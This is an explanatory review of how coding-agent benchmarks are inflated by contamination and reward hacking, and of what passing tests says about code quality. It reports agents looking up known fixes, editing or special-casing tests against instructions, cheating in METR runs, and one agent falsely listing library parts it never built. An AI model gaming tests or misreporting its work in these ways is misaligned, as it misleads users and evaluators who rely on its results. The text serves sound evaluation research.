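In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the problem more directly for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. The model found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%. Jain then removed the history and limited internet access to package downloads. The table shows how many points each model then lost on two benchmarks.

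| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 20.7 | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on Pro before the restrictions, so runs that retrieved the fix contributed about 55 points. The score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so the agent could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Losing ordinary documentation may also have caused some of the drop, in which case copying raised the score by less than 14 points.

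Newer Claude models lost more than older ones, while GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Jain notes that the results depend on the instructions. Agents tried to find answers more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping.

A sudden rise on a single benchmark is a useful warning sign. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a model in training at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, but its results on other benchmarks hadn't risen in the same way. The team traced the jump to project history left in the task images.

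### Programs that fit the tests but not the request

A passing program often doesn't reveal whether the model misunderstood the prompt or deliberately wrote code to fit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the prompt. In a job-ordering task, for example, a test might supply `build test` and require `test` to come first. A correct program would fail this test, so any program that passes violates the prompt.

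They made such versions of tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the developers' patch and an empty patch both failed. They let the agents read and edit the tests, but instructed them in the prompt not to change the tests and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification.

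GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. These figures are perhaps better evidence of gaming, because a model might assume it has misunderstood a detail when it sees a single odd result, but two contradictory tests can't both be right. Some agents changed the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

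The rates measure how often agents game the tests when they can't pass them honestly. They don't show how much an ordinary benchmark score is inflated, since most ordinary tasks can be solved honestly and the agent usually can't see the tests that decide its score. The rates also depend heavily on the setup. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

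Newer models still game tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview gamed the tests on 37.5% of a separate set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were instructed not to, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts both exploiting faults in the environment and using methods that the task forbids. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

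| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

Discarding the runs removed all the data for several long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting these runs as failures is sensible for a leaderboard, because the agent didn't do the requested work, but it is riskier for a safety assessment, because the agent might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

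How much a model can gain by gaming depends on the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for wrong programs that would pass the tests and found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, even though that benchmark had been extensively repaired. One program handled only the queries that appeared in the tests. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, the audit found such programs for only 2 of 62 tasks. These figures count tasks that can be gamed, and agents may exploit far fewer in practice.

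### What the defences cost

No single defence covers all three routes, and most make results harder to check or compare.

| Defence | What it prevents | Cost in openness | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Recalling answers from training, until new models train on them | None | Each batch may differ in difficulty, so older models have to run again. |
| Private tasks | Recalling answers or finding them online | Outsiders can't inspect the prompts or tests. | Outsiders can't test other models on the same tasks. |
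| Tests withheld from the agent | Writing code for particular tests | Small if the evaluator publishes the tests later | Agents get less feedback than those that can see the tests. |
| No later history, restricted internet | Looking up the fix | None | Scores don't match those from unrestricted runs. |
| Review of run records | Crediting visible cheating | Others need the records to check the verdicts. | Rates depend on the reviewer's rules. |

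Private tasks give strong protection but require a lot of trust. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. OpenAI did not disclose the benchmark's contents or how it was vetted. Outsiders could not have audited SWE-bench Verified and Pro if their tasks had been private. Privacy is also incomplete when the model runs on another company's servers, because the evaluator has to send that company the prompt and any code the model reads.

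Private code can be expensive to obtain, which limits the number of tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks on code licensed from real companies, with each model attempting each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%. If a model's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of ten tasks alone gives its score a standard error of about 9 points. The 5-point lead is therefore weak evidence of which model would do better on other company code.

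Publishing some tasks and keeping similar ones private is a good compromise. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 from companies' private code. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, while a much lower score on the held-out ones could reveal contamination. But the groups come from different projects, so a lower score could also mean that the held-out tasks are harder. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tasks and adding "canary strings", unique pieces of text that help companies filter a benchmark out of their training data. Both measures depend on the cooperation of everyone who copies or collects the data.

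In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from agents brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored honest performance, though agents could still write code to fit the tests. Agents can also find hidden tests online. Jain describes one that found a website with a benchmark's hidden tests and reference solution.

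For tasks from public projects, removing the later history is an easy choice because it has almost no downside. Whether to block internet access is a harder decision, because programmers normally use it. Epoch AI removes the later history and blocks the network on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS hides the history and blocks GitHub's addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to game the evaluation. Artificial Analysis leaves the internet open on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, one of its current benchmarks, and gives a score of zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the original solution.

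This approach relies on reviewing what each agent did, and reviewers need a precise rule. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Artificial Analysis lets agents read documentation but fails any that obtain the task's answer from elsewhere. An agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself still passes. *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts even blocked or reversed attempts as cheating, as long as the agent's commands show their purpose. It doesn't require the agent to state an intention, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. The two rules would give different cheating rates for identical runs.

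Models usually read the records first because there are too many for people to read. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a model helped to give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1, where about 0.3 marks the first suspicious action and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. For *OWE-Bench*, people checked every violation the model reviewers reported and published the 11 borderline cases they didn't count. Such checks catch false accusations but not cheating that the models miss. Model reviewers that Zhong and colleagues tested on known cheating caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. If a reviewer that detects 50% of cheating correctly flags 5% of runs, the true rate of cheating is probably closer to 10%.

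## What passing the tests says about the code's usefulness

Suppose a job-ordering program passes sound tests, and the model had not seen the answer or exploited a gap in the tests. The program prints valid orders, reports cycles and finishes in time. It could still be a single 300-line function with variables called `a1` and `a2`, and the agent may have rewritten unrelated build scripts while adding it to a project. These problems don't matter to someone who runs the program once and deletes it, but they do matter to a team that has to maintain the code for years.

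### What functional tests leave out

Ordinary functional tests compare outputs, so they miss much of what a reviewer looks for. Evaluators can check some of the missing qualities by running code:

| Quality | Can running code test it? |
|---|---|
| Speed and memory use | Yes, by measuring correct programs on large inputs. |
| Security | Partly. A test can try specific attacks, but not the ones nobody thought of. |
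| Fit with the project | Partly. Build, formatting and style tools catch some violations. A reviewer has to judge whether the code reuses what the project already has. |
| Scope of the change | No, but a script can compare the changed files and lines with set limits. |
| Maintainability | Only indirectly, by asking for further changes to the same code and testing those. |

The ten successive requests in *EvoWeb* test maintainability to some extent, because an agent that writes messy code early has to work with it later.

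### Would maintainers accept the patch?

METR (2026) compared test results with project maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they would with a real contribution, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

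The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original developers' patches, which the projects had merged (accepted into their main code) years before. They accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could be between about 54% and 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Even at 54%, the gap would be about 16 points.

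Part of the gap comes from functional faults, many of which better tests could have caught. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others for poor style or for not following the project's conventions.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

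### Turning maintainers' standards into a benchmark

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less serious criteria such as readability. Code that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria met.

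The grading uses several methods:

- Hidden tests check behaviour. If a solution uses different names from the reference, a language model can adapt the tests to it before they run.
- The project's own commands check that the code builds and follows its formatting rules.
- The harness runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, as SWE-bench's FAIL_TO_PASS tests do.
- A script checks which files the agent changed and by how much.
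- A language model judges design and readability.

Each task's author also tried to pass the task with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether it would fail.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores mix functional failures with quality failures, so they don't show how much working code was unfit to merge.

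One task shows what the quality criteria add. The agent has to create a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a project. Some warnings run over several lines, and one blocker requires the whole message to go through the function. Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the others directly to standard error. This prints the same text in the same place as a correct solution, so no test of the output can distinguish the two. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each message will go there. A maintainer has good reason to object, though zero is a harsh score for a flaw that has no effect yet.

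Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Both models kept the top two places, but Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third to sixth of the eight models listed.

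That result is some reassurance that Cognition didn't bias the benchmark towards its own product. But the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check the blockers or Lu and colleagues' claim that wrong solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-bench Pro.

### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, November 2026) reported that the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real project. The agent receives a brief handoff and has to gather the requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues, some of whose information conflicts.

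Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, explains that the share of tests passed can differ from the share of assignments completed because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. If an agent passes 60% of the tests on nine assignments and all of them on a tenth, it has passed an average of 64% of the tests per assignment but completed only 10% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the new tests and completed 8 assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. The assignments are also large, with reference solutions that add almost 3,000 lines across 60 files on average.

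Missing information explains only part of this. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed 8 assignments. Most of the extra passes must have been on assignments that still failed at least one test. Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to implement requirements it had already learned, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement.

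An unfinished assignment can still save a developer work, but only if the developer can find out what is missing. The agent's own report is a poor guide, since 255 of the 826 requirements (31%) that Opus 5.5 reported as complete failed their tests. One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues in the simulation, so real colleagues might produce different results. The gap between partial and complete work also appears outside this simulation. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stripe benchmark of payment integrations on which the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

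### A perfect score without the requested library

A program that passes every test may still not be what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and asked them to rebuild it for Angular, another toolkit, as a library that other programmers could include in their applications. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as sorting rows and resizing columns, and the original passed all of them.

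A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to display the library's table. The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent with two models under three conditions, three times each:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
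- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions didn't include that caution.

Agents with access to the tests saw each test's name and result but never its code. The researchers then checked whether the demo of each finished table used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, or had its own copy of the code.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed in each run | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
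|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With the caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With the caution | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the caution | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With access to the tests, they passed nearly everything, but in 7 of 12 runs the demo handled at least one of the four functions itself rather than through the library. In those cases, the library either contained an unused version of the function or lacked it entirely. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, yet the agent's final message listed reusable table parts among its work. In the run that scored 161, the agent never ran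 the tests and delivered a real library.

To confirm the inspection, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with empty ones and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to passing them. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

Access to the tests also affected work that the tests didn't measure. All three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests. None of the six Claude runs with access included either.

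Ma and colleagues are right that the tests were fair, since any correct version would pass them, but the tests measured the demo when the user had asked for the library. An evaluator could fix this by specifying the library's interface in the prompt and testing it through a demo that the agent can't change. The researchers did something similar for the runs without access. The agents delivered no demo in those runs, so the researchers wrote one for each library to score it. Running the code can therefore show whether a library works, as long as the tests use the library.

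The experiment had one task and three runs per condition, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is. The result is probably more relevant to everyday use than to leaderboards, because most benchmarks hide their tests from the agent, whereas programmers often tell an agent to keep working until the tests pass.

### Testing security and speed

A security test runs an attack and checks that the attack fails. Patir and colleagues wrote functional and security tests for each of 307 tasks and counted a program as successful only if it passed both sets. They tested ten models in Python, C++ and JavaScript. Even the strongest model passed both sets on fewer than 15% of tasks in every language, although its functional pass rate in Python was nearly 39%. Two of the three coding agents tested did no better than a comparable model writing the program directly.

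The tasks come from collections of security problems, so they probably offer more chances to write unsafe code than ordinary work does. Many failures also involved the form of the output, which the prompts may not have specified clearly enough. The result is good evidence that scores on functional tests overstate how often code is both correct and safe, but the 15% figure doesn't apply to programming in general.

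Speed is harder to measure than correctness because a program's running time changes from one run to the next. Other software may be using the processor, the processor's speed varies, and the data may already be in fast memory. Suppose two correct job-ordering programs take 1.00 and 1.05 seconds on average, and each timing varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. If the evaluator times each program once, the slower one will look faster about 36% of the time. If the evaluator compares the averages of 30 timings each, this falls to about 3%. Checking whether the programs meet a generous limit of 10 seconds takes less care, since both finish well within it.

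*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured the time, memory and energy used by 9,455 correct programs from 13 models in seven languages. It compared programs only if they solved the same problem in the same language. On 99 LeetCode problems, 12 of the 13 models passed more than 90% of their attempts, so correctness barely separated them. But correct programs from the slowest model took 1.6 times as long to run on average as those from the fastest, GPT-6 Astra. On ten programs with heavier calculations, the largest gap was a factor of 3.6.

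Very short runs are hard to time, so Rua and colleagues excluded LeetCode problems that typically run in under 10 milliseconds. For the ten heavier programs, they chose inputs large enough that a C++ version would run for about a second. They also favoured LeetCode problems on which slow and fast solutions differ most. This selection makes the models easier to compare but probably exaggerates how much the choice of model matters for an average program. The model that wrote the fastest code varied by language, with Claude Opus 5.5 leading in Python and PHP on the LeetCode problems.

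### What human review can't replace

These gaps are not a reason to replace tests with human review. Once the tests exist, a harness can run them on thousands of programs, and anyone with the same files can repeat the result. But FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours to prepare, or about 40 hours each.

Reviewers also disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the developer-written patches that their own projects had once merged. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. But they rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was over small remaining changes. This disagreement doesn't explain the models' lower results, because METR found a similar gap when it counted any passing patch that was more than 80% of the way there as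 a success.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and METR found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, and later audits found many more overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. Still, it makes sense to run the tests first and have people review only the code that passes.

### Do rankings predict results on real work?

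A buyer may not need to know exactly how useful an agent is, as long as the best agent on a benchmark is also the best at the buyer's work. There is little direct evidence on whether it is. The closest comes from METR's study, in which Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. These scores are nearly tied, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

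Comparing benchmarks with one another provides indirect evidence. These are some of the scores in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026):

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% | 37.7% | 81.5% | 7.6% |

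SWE-1.7 comes last on all four benchmarks, so a large difference in ability seems to carry over from one kind of task to another. But SWE-2 is within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, ahead of it on two other benchmarks, and scores less than half as much on Terminal-Bench 4. If rankings change this much between benchmarks, a small lead on one of them is weak evidence about work that resembles none of them. Fable 5.1 has a small, uncertain lead over GPT-6 Astra on the private company code that Specific Labs used, but GPT-6 Astra scores higher on three of these benchmarks.

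A model's high score doesn't guarantee that people work faster with it. METR reported in 2025 that open-source developers were slower when they used AI, at a time when the leading models solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of current ones.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) recommends comparing a benchmark's changes with those the team has already completed, for example by how many files and directories they affect. Agents tended to succeed on changes that were less spread out, so a benchmark of small, local fixes will probably overstate how well an agent handles changes that span a whole project. A team with suitable tests can also turn some of its own completed changes into tasks, run the leading agents on them, and have the code's maintainers review the solutions that pass.
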